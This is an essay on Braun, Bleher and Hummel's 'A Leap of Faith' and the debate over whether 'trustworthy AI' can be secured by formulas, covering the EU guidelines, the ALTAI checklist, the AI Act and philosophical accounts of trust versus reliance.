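# Braun, Bleher and Hummel on whether "trustworthy AI" has a formula

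## The essay and the European guidelines behind it

"Trustworthy AI" is a policy term for artificial intelligence that deserves people's trust. It came into wide use after April 2019, when a group of experts advising the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, published ethics guidelines under that name. Companies, auditors and legislators adopted the term, and one stated aim of the EU's main law on AI is to promote trustworthy AI. Philosophers have been less comfortable with the term, and some doubt that people can trust a machine rather than just rely on it to work.

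Braun, Bleher and Hummel argued in *A Leap of Faith* (2021) that both advocates and critics of trustworthy AI are mistaken about trust. Matthias Braun holds the chair of social ethics in the Protestant theology faculty at Bonn, where his research includes digital twins (detailed computer models of a real person or thing), according to the University of Bonn's profile *Matthias Braun*. He, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel have all written on the ethics of AI in medicine. *A Leap of Faith*, subtitled "Is There a Formula for 'Trustworthy' AI?", appeared in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal (volume 51, issue 3, pages 17–22). This account of the essay is based on its abstract and other scholars' descriptions of it, and any reasoning added beyond those sources is marked as reconstruction.

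Braun and colleagues begin by observing that trust has become a buzzword in debates about society, democracy and new technology, and give the expert group's call for trustworthy AI as a prominent example. They argue that both proponents and critics of that idea have flawed views of what trust is. They do not treat trust merely as a way to get society to accept AI sooner. People grant trust through leaps of faith, acting even though their reasons do not guarantee the outcome. Trust therefore stays, they argue, "precarious, fragile, and resistant to promotion through formulaic approaches", by which they presumably mean attempts to produce trust by meeting a fixed set of conditions.

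The abstract ends by discussing distrust, a wary or suspicious attitude that is more than an absence of trust. Braun and colleagues think distrust matters and does some good in public deliberation because it enables people to forgo a technology, constrain its power and exercise meaningful human control. Such control is substantial enough for people to steer an automated system and answer for its results.

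The expert group's documents are a good example of a formula for trust, and it is hard to judge whether trust can be reduced to a formula without having looked at one. The abstract contains no criticism of any particular European requirement and no mention of the checklist that the group published in 2020, so it would be a mistake to read the essay as a line-by-line critique of either.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

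Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, uses the case of a driver who goes through a green light at a busy crossing. The driver can go on with confidence because she trusts strangers to stop at red, and she may die if one of them doesn't. She also counts on the signal to change when it should, but this is reliance rather than trust, because the signal has no motives for her to make assumptions about. If a man in the side road is looking at his phone and she can't see it, she still trusts him, but he is not trustworthy.

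Most definitions of trust involve depending on someone or something under uncertainty, in a way that leaves one vulnerable. People disagree about what else trust requires, and small differences in wording determine whether AI can be an object of trust. Kuipers, a computer scientist, borrows a definition of trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions *or* behaviour. Because of the "or", positive expectations about behaviour are enough, so the driver can trust the signal after all. Kuipers acknowledges that people speak of trusting the strength of a rope or the accuracy of a sensor.

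Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, give a simple definition of trust in which the uncertainty is about the other party's intentions. They take no side on whether AI has intentions, but they note the philosophical view that it has none, and so may be reliable but is not the kind of thing one can trust. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, reports the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. The drivers at the crossing and the road authority that maintains the signal have such commitments, but the signal itself does not.

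Trustworthiness also gives us a standard for criticising trust. Laux and colleagues call trust well placed when its degree matches how trustworthy its object is. People can trust blindly or mistrust without good reason, so raising public trust in AI without improving the AI would not be an achievement.

### From principles to a checklist

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, published a first draft of its guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and published the final version on 8 April 2019. According to the Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, where robustness covers both the technology and the social setting in which people use it. The group left legal questions largely to lawyers and concentrated on ethics and robustness.

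The group drew four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, openness about what a system is for and how it reaches its results). Because these are too abstract to build a system from, the group derived seven requirements from them: human agency and oversight, which means that people can make informed decisions and supervise the system; robustness and safety; transparency; privacy and proper data management; fair and non-discriminatory treatment of a diverse public; consideration for the well-being of society and the environment; and accountability.

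Each requirement covers several more specific demands. Robustness, for instance, includes a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, and accountability includes auditability and a way for people to seek redress.

The last layer is a list of assessment questions. The guidelines included a draft, which organisations could try out between June and December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group published ALTAI, the revised list, as a document and a web tool on 17 July 2020.

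Fairness shows how the layers connect. As a principle, it has a substantive side (a just distribution of benefits and costs, without unfair bias) and a procedural one (people can contest decisions that affect them). The matching requirement turns this into three tasks: avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those it affects throughout its life. Suppose a company is building software that sorts job applications. When its staff work through ALTAI, they have to answer whether they have procedures against creating or reinforcing unfair bias, in both the data and the algorithm's design, and whether they assessed which groups the system's results might affect disproportionately. ALTAI also includes advice to consult stakeholders and to keep collecting their feedback after the system is in use.

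These are sensible questions, and they might well prompt a team to think about older applicants for the first time. But "yes, we assessed that" records only that the team made an assessment, not what it found or how large a gap between groups it was willing to accept. The answer also has no official standing. Inside Global Tech noted in its *AI Update* (2020) that ALTAI was not mandatory, that it had no certification scheme through which a company could signal adherence, and that organisations could add or ignore elements as they saw fit. An applicant whom the software rejects may never learn that the checklist exists. ALTAI may do quite well at making developers think, but it would be odd to expect it to produce trust in people who never see it.

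The expert group anticipated the philosophers' worry, and its glossary suggests a more careful view than the slogan does. The group adopted a definition from the research literature on which trust is a set of beliefs about another's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on another in a risky situation, or both. It conceded that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and explained that it also meant trust in the people and processes involved throughout a system's life. The definition is loose enough to avoid the worry, since people can depend on software in a risky situation without thinking it benevolent. But because the definition is so loose, the same word covers trust in a hospital's staff and dependence on the hospital's software, which the critics want to keep apart.

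### What became of the guidelines in the AI Act

The Commission was more open about why it wanted trust. In a 2020 white paper, quoted by Laux and colleagues, it called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and proposed an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to use the technology. This is very close to the idea of trust as an accelerator, which Braun and colleagues reject, whether or not they had the white paper in mind.

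The Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The guidelines appear in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. The legislators write in *Recital 7* (European Commission's AI Act site) that common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. In *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they list the expert group's seven requirements again but call them "non-binding ethical principles" that can serve as a basis for codes of conduct and inform voluntary standards. Some of the guidelines' content did become binding. Providers of high-risk systems, which include software for sorting CVs or scoring exams, will have legal duties concerning data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

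Those duties do not apply yet. The rest of the Act has been taking effect in stages, as the European Parliament's research service sets out in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it last updated on 21 October 2026. Bans on eight practices, including social scoring, began in February 2025, and most of the other rules followed in August 2026. A ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover.

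Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so these standards are the nearest thing to an official formula for trustworthy AI. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The European Commission nonetheless writes on its page *AI Act* that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

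Laux and colleagues think this kind of assurance rests on a confusion. They reviewed research on trust in AI in the public sector and compared it with the Commission's 2021 proposal. They argue that "trustworthy" had come to mean "of acceptable risk" in the proposal, which banned practices with unacceptable risks and allowed high-risk systems onto the market once the remaining risks were acceptable and the system had passed a conformity assessment. Laux and colleagues trace the idea to the guidelines, where the expert group had already written of preventing "unacceptable harm".

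That is a confusion partly because somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable. Under the proposal, this would mostly be the developer, who wants to sell the system. For many high-risk systems, the developer could choose between an internal check and an outside auditor. A citizen whose benefit claim the system handles might judge the same risk differently, and unlike a dissatisfied customer, she often cannot go elsewhere.

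Research on risk does not support the equation either. Studies find that trust in institutions and the perceived acceptability of risks are correlated, but do not establish which causes the other. If trust comes first, people must already trust the AI Act and its enforcers before the Act can reassure them about AI. If acceptability comes first, trust will depend on how AI treats people and on their broader attitude to it, and a certificate will do little to create it. Neither possibility gives much reason to expect expert assessments to generate public trust by themselves.

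Laux and colleagues also object to the timing. They argue that trustworthiness has to be established and maintained through repeated controls, communication and accountability, which a label given to a complex system before it reaches the market cannot deliver. They overstate their case somewhat. According to Ferrario, the final Act also requires providers to monitor a high-risk system in use, and a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that high-risk systems help to make about them, whereas Laux and colleagues had found no defined role for such people in the proposal. Their central complaint still applies, though, because the final text still requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" and leaves much of that judgment to providers.

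Ferrario's own proposal includes a literal formula. Every AI system would have a "trustworthiness profile" of documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and transparency, and a mathematical function would condense the system's record on them into a single signal that auditors could follow over time. The formula may be useful for tracking trustworthiness, but one of Ferrario's illustrations shows that it doesn't settle whether to trust a system. A hospital's triage software goes through a month of overnight updates. Its accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that it is still the same system, yet some clinicians say they no longer trust it, because its explanations have become useless to them. A good enough profile would presumably register that, but the clinicians would still have to decide whether to trust the software again once the signal had recovered.

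Laux and colleagues are more hopeful about what regulators can do here than Braun and colleagues appear to be. They agree that nobody can create trust on command, so they conclude that signalling trustworthiness is the most promising option. They add that signalling may fail. For example, people whose communities have suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that most others accept.

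## Two accounts of trust that the essay rejects

Braun and colleagues reject the "flawed pictures" of trust held by proponents and critics, but the abstract does not name any of these people. I reconstructed the two pictures below from the views of people who hold something close to them. Many policymakers and companies think that good design produces trust, which then leads to adoption. Many philosophers think that nobody can really trust a machine, however well it is designed.

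### Trust as something to build

Isaac, in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, states the proponents' view that once technologies are trustworthy, society will come to trust them, which will help them spread. The Commission made the same assumption about adoption when it blamed slow uptake of AI on a lack of trust. The assumption has a sensible basis. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give the example of a system that recommends medical treatments. If neither doctors nor patients trust it, they probably won't follow its advice, even when doing so would help the patients.

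To find out how widespread this way of thinking is, Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, combined the samples from five earlier reviews of AI guidelines and added documents that those reviews had left out. She removed duplicates, which left about 100 of the more than 120 documents. She looked at how each document used the word "trustworthiness", who was supposed to trust whom, and what trust was supposed to achieve, without defining trustworthiness in advance. The sample leans towards English texts, and Reinhardt writes of "most" or "few" guidelines instead of giving counts, so her survey is better evidence of a general tendency than of its exact extent.

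When the guidelines discuss trust, they mostly treat it as a good thing to build, foster or increase, and only a few warn against trusting too much. They also value it mainly for its results. An Australian government framework, for example, lists what AI could do for the economy, inclusion and the environment, then says that citizens will need to trust AI applications for the country to get these benefits.

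Reinhardt agrees that trust is valuable as a means, but says most of the guidelines overlook the vulnerability that comes with it. She also thinks guideline writers overestimate how much control they have, because people still have to grant their trust. If adoption is the goal, it can even be tempting to earn trust in the wrong way. For example, people trust a virtual assistant more readily when it has a human-sounding voice, but the voice is no evidence that the assistant deserves their trust.

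Reinhardt found many proposed conditions for trustworthy AI across the collection, including all seven of the expert group's requirements, predictability, control over one's own data and, in one case, women's economic empowerment. No single principle appeared throughout. She concludes that "trustworthiness" is in danger of becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good, including the justice and respect for rights that they often fail to achieve among themselves; a concept that broad is of little use to a developer.

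Simion and Kelp see a related problem in lists such as ALTAI. Even if a list correctly sorted every familiar system into trustworthy and untrustworthy, we still wouldn't know why explainability belongs on it, or whether the list would work for an unusual system.

The principles on these lists can also conflict. For example, nobody can have both transparency and privacy with regard to the same thing. Reinhardt found that guideline writers rarely discuss such conflicts or how they affect a system's trustworthiness. A developer can therefore favour whichever principle suits the product and still call the result trustworthy, and users can't tell which principles were sacrificed. Reinhardt mentions some ways forward (a much shorter list, a fixed order of priority, or giving up the word "trustworthiness" for AI) but doesn't choose between them.

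Transparency is also a good test of whether design produces trust. Reinhardt points out that it reduces uncertainty and so reduces the need for trust. Someone who understood a system completely would know what it was going to do. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews how several disciplines study trust. It reports that increasing trust is one of the main goals of research on explainable AI, but that explanations don't consistently increase it and in many cases lower it. This isn't necessarily a failure, because an explanation that exposes an error ought to lower trust. But people sometimes trust a system merely because it gives them the illusion of an explanation.

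The assumption that adoption depends on trust is also questionable. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. A hospital still has good reasons to want a safe and fair system, but it shouldn't assume that staff and patients will therefore trust it, and it can't infer from heavy use that they do.

### Trust as something only people can receive

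Freiman's *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) offers some evidence of what Braun and colleagues had in mind as the critics' picture of trust. Freiman describes an "anthropocentric" view on which trust requires a human quality such as goodwill, so that only people, or at a stretch groups of people, can be trusted. According to Freiman, Braun and colleagues find this view too narrow, citing a prosthesis, a guide dog and institutions as counterexamples, and ask the sceptics not to oppose the project of trustworthy AI. That makes them rather friendlier to the project than the abstract alone suggests.

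Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the bluntest sceptics, helped to write the EU guidelines as a member of the expert group. When they came out, he published an article about them, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI will just make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. In another passage, which Freiman quotes, he called the trustworthy AI story "a marketing narrative invented by industry".

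One can accept either complaint without the other, since a company could easily exploit a meaningful term. Metzinger still wanted Europe to continue the project. He thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject, though he wasn't proud of the compromise. In a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right. He also described how ethically trustworthy technology might become Europe's selling point, although he considers the phrase "trustworthy AI" nonsense.

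Metzinger asserts that machines can't be trustworthy, and Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) tries to prove it. Ryan starts from the premise that nothing can be worthy of trust unless it is possible to trust it. He then takes three accounts of trust from the philosophical literature. On all three, if I trust someone to do something, I am confident that he will do it, I think he is competent, and I am vulnerable to what he does. Ryan grants that AI can meet these conditions. People can be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, engineers can make it competent, and its passengers could get hurt. But the accounts differ on the other party's motives.

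On the affective account, a trusted person acts out of goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on him. A friend keeps my secret because he cares about me, not because he would get into trouble for telling it. Ryan assumes that being moved in this way requires feelings and that AI has none. Programmers can make a system imitate an emotional reaction, but nothing matters to the system itself.

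On the normative account, trusting someone involves expecting them to do what they *ought* to do, so they must be someone we can fairly blame if they don't. Ryan holds that AI can't bear moral responsibility. If a software fault makes a self-driving car crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to blame the car's autonomy. Ryan's practical objection to the term "trustworthy AI" is that calling the car trustworthy may make it easier for the company to shift the blame to the car.

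That leaves the rational account, which treats trust as just a prediction that the other party will perform, whatever their motives. AI easily meets this standard, but Ryan's final premise is that the rational account describes reliance, not trust. He concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that people should call it "reliable AI" instead. He was writing about narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Today's general-purpose chatbots don't fit the description of narrow AI very well, but his reasons would apply to them too if they neither feel anything nor bear responsibility.

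The case against the rational account rests largely on an example that Ryan takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. He has never done anything inappropriate to them, and they can predict with some confidence that he won't. If they know his motive, they may consider him reliable, but hardly trustworthy. If he started to mistreat them, he would disappoint them, but on Ryan's reading he couldn't betray them, because they never trusted him. On the rational account, only his record matters, so their prediction would have to count as trust. Ryan infers that the account leaves out whatever separates trust from reliance.

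The example works well against the claim that a clean record is enough for trust, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion about AI. The women withhold their trust because they know the employer has bad motives, contempt for them and fear of a lawsuit. A program that looks for tumours has no motives of this kind, and it isn't obvious that we should treat an absence of motives like the presence of bad ones.

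It is also strange to think that the women could only be disappointed, because their employer owes them fair treatment and can answer for his conduct. On the normative account, they could therefore blame him for a lapse. He lacks goodwill, which matters a great deal on some accounts of trust but not on others. On Hawley's view, as Simion and Kelp explain it, a person who meets his commitments can be trustworthy whatever his motives.

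Ryan also gives simpler examples. Nobody feels betrayed when a computer won't start or a lift is out of order, and he thinks that an owner whose dog tears up the sofa can at most be disappointed. Here he disagrees most directly with Braun and colleagues, who use the example of a guide dog. A blind man who lets his dog lead him across a road stakes his life on it, and the dog is responsive to him in a way that no lift is. Ryan could reply that the man really trusts the people who trained the dog. That may be partly true, but it seems a stretch to suppose that he trusts only them.

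Institutions are a weaker counterexample, at least against Ryan, because he accepts that people can trust organisations. On his account, an eBay customer can trust the company to protect her from fraud while merely relying on the website to work.

### Whether people already trust their cars

In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kelp and Simion object to the view that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. People ordinarily think they trust artefacts. Someone might trust their own car because it is nearly new, well maintained and a good make, and distrust a neighbour's old one, which hasn't passed a safety test in years. Cars can't betray anyone, so if the view is right, these people are wrong about their own attitudes. Its defenders then need an "error theory", an explanation of why so many people make the same mistake, and Kelp and Simion count this against the view.

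Ryan has a sort of error theory. He admits that people say they trust artefacts, but calls this misplaced trust and worries that they are treating machines as human. This explanation is plausible for someone who confides in a chatbot, but much less so for someone who distrusts an old car, since she knows it is a machine.

Ryan would do better to claim that "trust" has a looser sense. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) argue that we speak only figuratively of trusting cars and lamps. We are really just relying on them, and it would be inappropriate to demand an apology from a car that won't start. If that is right, drivers aren't making a mistake and Ryan doesn't need an error theory. But then people who speak loosely of trustworthy AI needn't be making a mistake either, and "conceptual nonsense" looks too harsh.

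Kelp and Simion also have a better argument, which doesn't depend on how people talk. They borrow Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others can predict he will bring some tomorrow, but he has no duty to, so they aren't entitled to feel betrayed if he stops. In this case a norm separates trust from reliance, and Kelp and Simion argue that norms apply to AI because AI has functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that beats at the wrong rate is malfunctioning. Likewise, a cancer-detecting program ought to recognise common tumours, even if a design flaw prevents it. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function.

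Kelp and Simion's account answers part of Ryan's argument. Ryan infers that because AI lacks goodwill and responsibility, we can only predict what it will do. Kelp and Simion show that we can also expect a program to find tumours in the sense that it is *supposed* to. But Ryan's normative account requires a party who can be blamed for a failure. A heart has a function, yet nobody resents it for failing, and having a function doesn't make a program answerable either.

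An example from J. Adam Carter, one of their commentators, shows the difficulty more clearly. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, and it might do this superbly while promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that the system would then be trustworthy with respect to keeping people watching, but not with respect to preventing conspiracy theorising, which isn't its function. This reply is consistent, but it is of little use to a viewer who wants to know whether the system deserves her trust when its function is to serve somebody else.

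Another motive for their theory is that AI is now much better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers, and patients who don't trust it may refuse to rely on it. They therefore want an account on which such trust can be rational. This is close to the proponents' concern with uptake. The benefits of trusting AI may be a good reason to hope that it can be trustworthy, but they are not evidence that it is the kind of thing one can trust.

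### Where the dispute stands

Durán and Pozzi survey the philosophical debate and treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", often responsibility, commitment or goodwill. Sceptics think AI can't supply the extra factor, and many add that pretending otherwise would let developers escape responsibility. Durán and Pozzi find these objections substantial and see a weakness in each of the main replies.

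Some philosophers credit AI with a minimal kind of agency. Starke and colleagues compare it to the Berlin key, which helps keep a building secure because a resident can't remove it from the lock without locking the door. It is doubtful that such minimal agency could carry any responsibility. In earlier work, Ferrario and two colleagues removed the moral element from the basic form of trust and defined it as reliance without monitoring. On this definition, a doctor who checks a system's recommendations for a while, finds them good and stops checking has begun to trust the system. Durán and Pozzi ask why this counts as trust, when she might just be relying on the system with less effort.

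Other philosophers explain trust in AI partly or wholly through the people behind it. Nickel thinks that a doctor trusts a system when she gives it some of her own discretion, and that its developers are then obliged to make sure it works as it should. Sutrop thinks that we only ever trust the people and institutions. Durán and Pozzi object that systems that keep learning may behave in ways their developers couldn't foresee.

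Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, proposes that the technology has to be reliable and the people involved trustworthy. Kelp and Simion have a good objection. Even if all the people in the network mean well and all the equipment works, the network can still treat some group unjustly, and members of that group would have no reason to trust it.

Durán and Pozzi recommend dealing thoroughly with the reliability of AI systems before asking whether anyone can trust them in a moral sense. Ryan and his opponents could both agree to that, but it would only postpone their disagreement.

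Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, doubt that the problem is a missing definition. Drawing on discussions among the heads of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University, they call trust a "boundary object", something that different groups share but interpret differently. They distinguish four worldviews: a technocratic one that treats trust as something to measure, a relational one concerned with agency and the social contract, a critical one that examines trust in relation to power, and a pragmatic one concerned with everyday verification. The standards-writers in Brussels fit the technocratic worldview fairly well, and Metzinger's remark about marketing fits the critical one.

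Ryan is harder to place among the four worldviews. He and Joubin both think of trust as a relationship, but Joubin, according to a summary by the university's Elliott School (2026), finds it in deep social connections that can include non-human agents. Ryan would call some of that trust misplaced. So the worldviews explain why engineers and ethicists often misunderstand each other, but people who share a worldview can still disagree about whether a machine can be trustworthy.

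Braun and colleagues want a third position, so they have to explain trust in a prosthesis without giving the prosthesis a mind. If neither goodwill nor blame separates this trust from reliance, the difference may lie in the person who trusts. The manufacturer must still be answerable when the prosthesis fails, or Ryan's practical worry remains. Ryan also takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill a point that proponents of design find awkward. Competent people with the same evidence should come to agree about how reliable something is, but nobody expects them to agree about whether to trust it. For example, two patients can read the same safety record, and one will put her full weight on the new leg while the other keeps hold of the rail.

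## Trust as a leap of faith

The patient who puts her full weight on the new leg goes further than the safety record does. Her reasons make it likely that the leg will hold, but they don't guarantee it, and she steps anyway. Braun and colleagues think that such leaps of faith are the *reason* why trust is precarious, fragile and resistant to formulaic promotion. A claim about what trust is thus leads to a claim about what policymakers can do. One plausible reconstruction of the reasoning is:

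1. People need trust only where they lack a guarantee of how things will turn out.
2. Evidence about a system narrows the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.
3. The person who trusts has to take the remaining step herself.
4. So no list of properties guarantees that anyone will trust a system that has them.

The last line follows from the others, but it is weaker than the claim in the abstract, because something can promote trust well without guaranteeing it. For example, a good vaccination campaign reliably raises the number of people who get vaccinated, even though it can't guarantee that any particular person will turn up.

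### Between knowing and not knowing

The idea that trust begins where knowledge runs out is much older than AI. In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, the sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) described confidence in a person as a hypothesis about his future conduct that is sure enough to act on. It lies between knowing and not knowing him, because trust requires some knowledge of a person but would be unnecessary if we knew everything about him. Simmel thought modern life depends on such confidence more than people realise. Most scientists, for example, use results they can't check themselves.

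Simmel supports the claim that trust needs uncertainty, and he is useful background whether or not Braun and colleagues had him in mind. But the uncertainty has to be in the person's evidence rather than in how sure she feels. A woman may feel completely certain that her sister will look after her children, and it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't trust her sister. Her reasons still don't rule out that her sister will let her down.

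Guido Möllering, a management scholar, built a theory of trust on Simmel's remarks. In *The Nature of Trust* (2001), he argued that people's grounds for trusting are much more weakly linked to their actual trust than researchers commonly assume. His later book chapter, *The Leap of Faith* (2006), gives the example of film crews, whose members often start a difficult project as strangers and seem to trust each other almost at once. They have some grounds for this, since a bad performance would damage anyone's reputation and they know what a camera operator or a sound engineer normally does. Their trust can also grow as the first days go well. But a colleague may still turn out to be careless or selfish. Quoting Simmel, Möllering says that trust "may rest upon particular reasons, but is not explained by them". He thinks that researchers who list these grounds have explained what trust builds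 on, but not how people deal with the remaining uncertainty.

Möllering calls the missing element "suspension". People treat the remaining uncertainty as if it had been resolved in their favour, although it is still there. He likes the image of a leap because it suggests that the person acts without being in full control.

Better evidence or stricter controls can't take this step for people because, as Möllering (2005) argues in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, the real choice is often between accepting the assurance one has and looking for more. Suppose a patient doubts a hospital's software, so the hospital hires an auditor. If the patient then doubts the auditor's competence, the government may start licensing auditors. This can go on for as long as people meet every doubt with another control. It stops when somebody judges for herself that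 the assurance she has is enough.

Accepting a possible loss doesn't always take a leap of faith. A casino accepts that some customers will win, but it knows the odds. Möllering accepts this, since he thinks trust matters only where people can't decide by strict calculation, which he takes to be the usual situation. "Leap" can also be too dramatic a word. Möllering reports the sociologist Anthony Giddens's view that the commitment involved in trust is often habitual and passive. Most people who swallow a prescribed pill, for example, do so without thinking about it. The argument still holds if the step needn't be conscious, but then the word "faith" makes the step sound grander than it is.

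Simmel also offers only weak support to anyone who wants to apply this idea of trust to machines. Möllering explains that Simmel considered a farmer's belief that his crops will grow to be only weak inductive knowledge, and thought that trust proper also involves one person's faith in another. A doctor who expects software to be right because it has usually been right seems rather like the farmer. So someone could accept Simmel's account and still agree with Ryan that people merely rely on AI rather than trust it.

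### The digital tumour board

A tumour board is a meeting where oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons work out the best treatment for a cancer patient. In *Diffused responsibility* (2022), Bleher and Braun discuss a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer that other researchers had proposed. The neural network compares a patient's data with those of earlier patients and with the features of radiation, surgery and systemic therapy (drugs that act on the whole body). It then scores each treatment and lists similar past cases.

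The developers trained the network on doctors' past decisions. So a high score for surgery means, roughly, that doctors would probably have operated in a similar case, not that surgery is likely to work. Bleher and Braun also acknowledge that it is unclear how the system would fit into a hospital's daily routine or what exactly it would improve compared with the ordinary meeting.

Suppose a hospital adopts the system and has a good answer to every ALTAI question. It has documented the data, checked for unfair bias and made sure a doctor can overrule the software. A woman with breast cancer and a rare genetic predisposition learns that surgery has the highest score. She still has to decide whether the earlier patients were enough like her, whether their doctors chose well, and whether her own oncologist has thought the recommendation through. Bleher and Braun imagine a clinician who fundamentally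 disagrees with the system but follows it anyway, because in her experience it has always been right.

The hospital could, for example, tell the woman that the data included eleven patients with her predisposition, and that nine of them did well after surgery. That would help, but she would still have to decide how much comfort to take from so few patients.

Even a large amount of data can leave out what matters most, as a case in Andreas Kaminski's lecture on *Trust and AI* (2023) shows. Researchers used records of about 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict who was at high risk, and a neural network did so most accurately. A simpler model, which produced readable rules, classed patients with asthma as low risk, which meant they should be treated as outpatients. The pattern was in the data, but only because hospitals had watched asthma patients so closely that fewer of them died. Sending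 them home would have been dangerous. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. He worried most about other, equally risky patterns that the network might have learned but the simpler model hadn't, because nobody would know to fix them.

Evidence doesn't always leave such a large gap. Someone who checks a bill with a calculator isn't taking a leap of faith in any interesting sense. Evidence falls short of certainty for almost everything, so this premise supports little until we know how far short it falls. The argument applies much better to the woman with breast cancer, for whom the gap is wide and the stakes are high.

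Opacity also explains only part of the gap. Bleher and Braun discuss the philosopher Alex London's view that doctors' decisions are often hard to explain, and that proof of a system's accuracy should come before explanations of how it works. Most patients know little about the biochemistry of their medicines, but they accept the risk of side effects if they expect the drug to help. Even if the tumour board were perfectly transparent, the woman would still have to decide without knowing how things would turn out.

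Bleher and Braun make a similar point about the people who treat the patient. They hold that taking responsibility always involves "daring". However much a doctor reduces the risks of a treatment plan, she can't foresee every harm, so approving it and agreeing to answer for the outcome still takes something like a leap of faith.

The doctor may have to answer for a bad result, though, while the patient has to live with it. Bleher and Braun also want responsibility to stay open to revision as circumstances change, but a patient can't undo an operation. Still, the doctor's daring may make the patient's leap more reasonable. If the hospital names a physician who will answer for the decision, the woman can rely on that person's commitment as well as a score. This would also ease Ryan's worry that talk of trustworthy machines lets people escape blame.

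### Deserving trust and producing it

There could still be a formula for whether the tumour board *deserves* trust. Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, have come closest to one. They start from a "contract", which is any behaviour that people expect of a system, such as being equally accurate for younger and older patients. The EU guidelines are one of their main sources of contracts. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if she perceives a risk, perceives the system as trustworthy in this way, and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. By this standard, a patient who has never imagined that the software could be wrong doesn't trust it, even if she follows its advice calmly.

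Jacovi and colleagues then call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If doctors trust the tumour board because its recommendations are good, their trust should fall when researchers make the recommendations worse. If they trust it because it has an attractive screen, their trust won't change, and that trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent.

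This account is mostly compatible with Braun and colleagues' position, though it may look like the kind of formula they oppose. Jacovi and colleagues write that trust and trustworthiness are "entirely disentangled", so people can trust a bad system or fail to trust a good one. The survey *Ethical and Governance Challenges of AI in Medical Imaging and Diagnostics* makes the same point about hospitals, where a system can satisfy high-level expectations about fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability and still fail in practice because clinicians don't trust its output. Meeting a contract is a way to deserve trust, but neither work treats it as a guarantee of being trusted.

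The attractive interface in a study cited by Jacovi and colleagues is more of a problem for the leap-of-faith thesis. It could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. That looks very much like a formula for producing trust, and con artists have others. If "resistant to promotion through formulaic approaches" means that no technique reliably raises people's trust, the claim is probably false.

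The thesis is more plausible as a claim about trust that people give for good reasons. A developer can improve the system and show people honest evidence of the improvement, which should raise warranted trust on average. But each person still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for her, and a technique that bypasses her judgment produces a less valuable kind of trust. This makes the thesis more modest, since formulas can then influence good trust as well as bad, although they can't make the decision for her.

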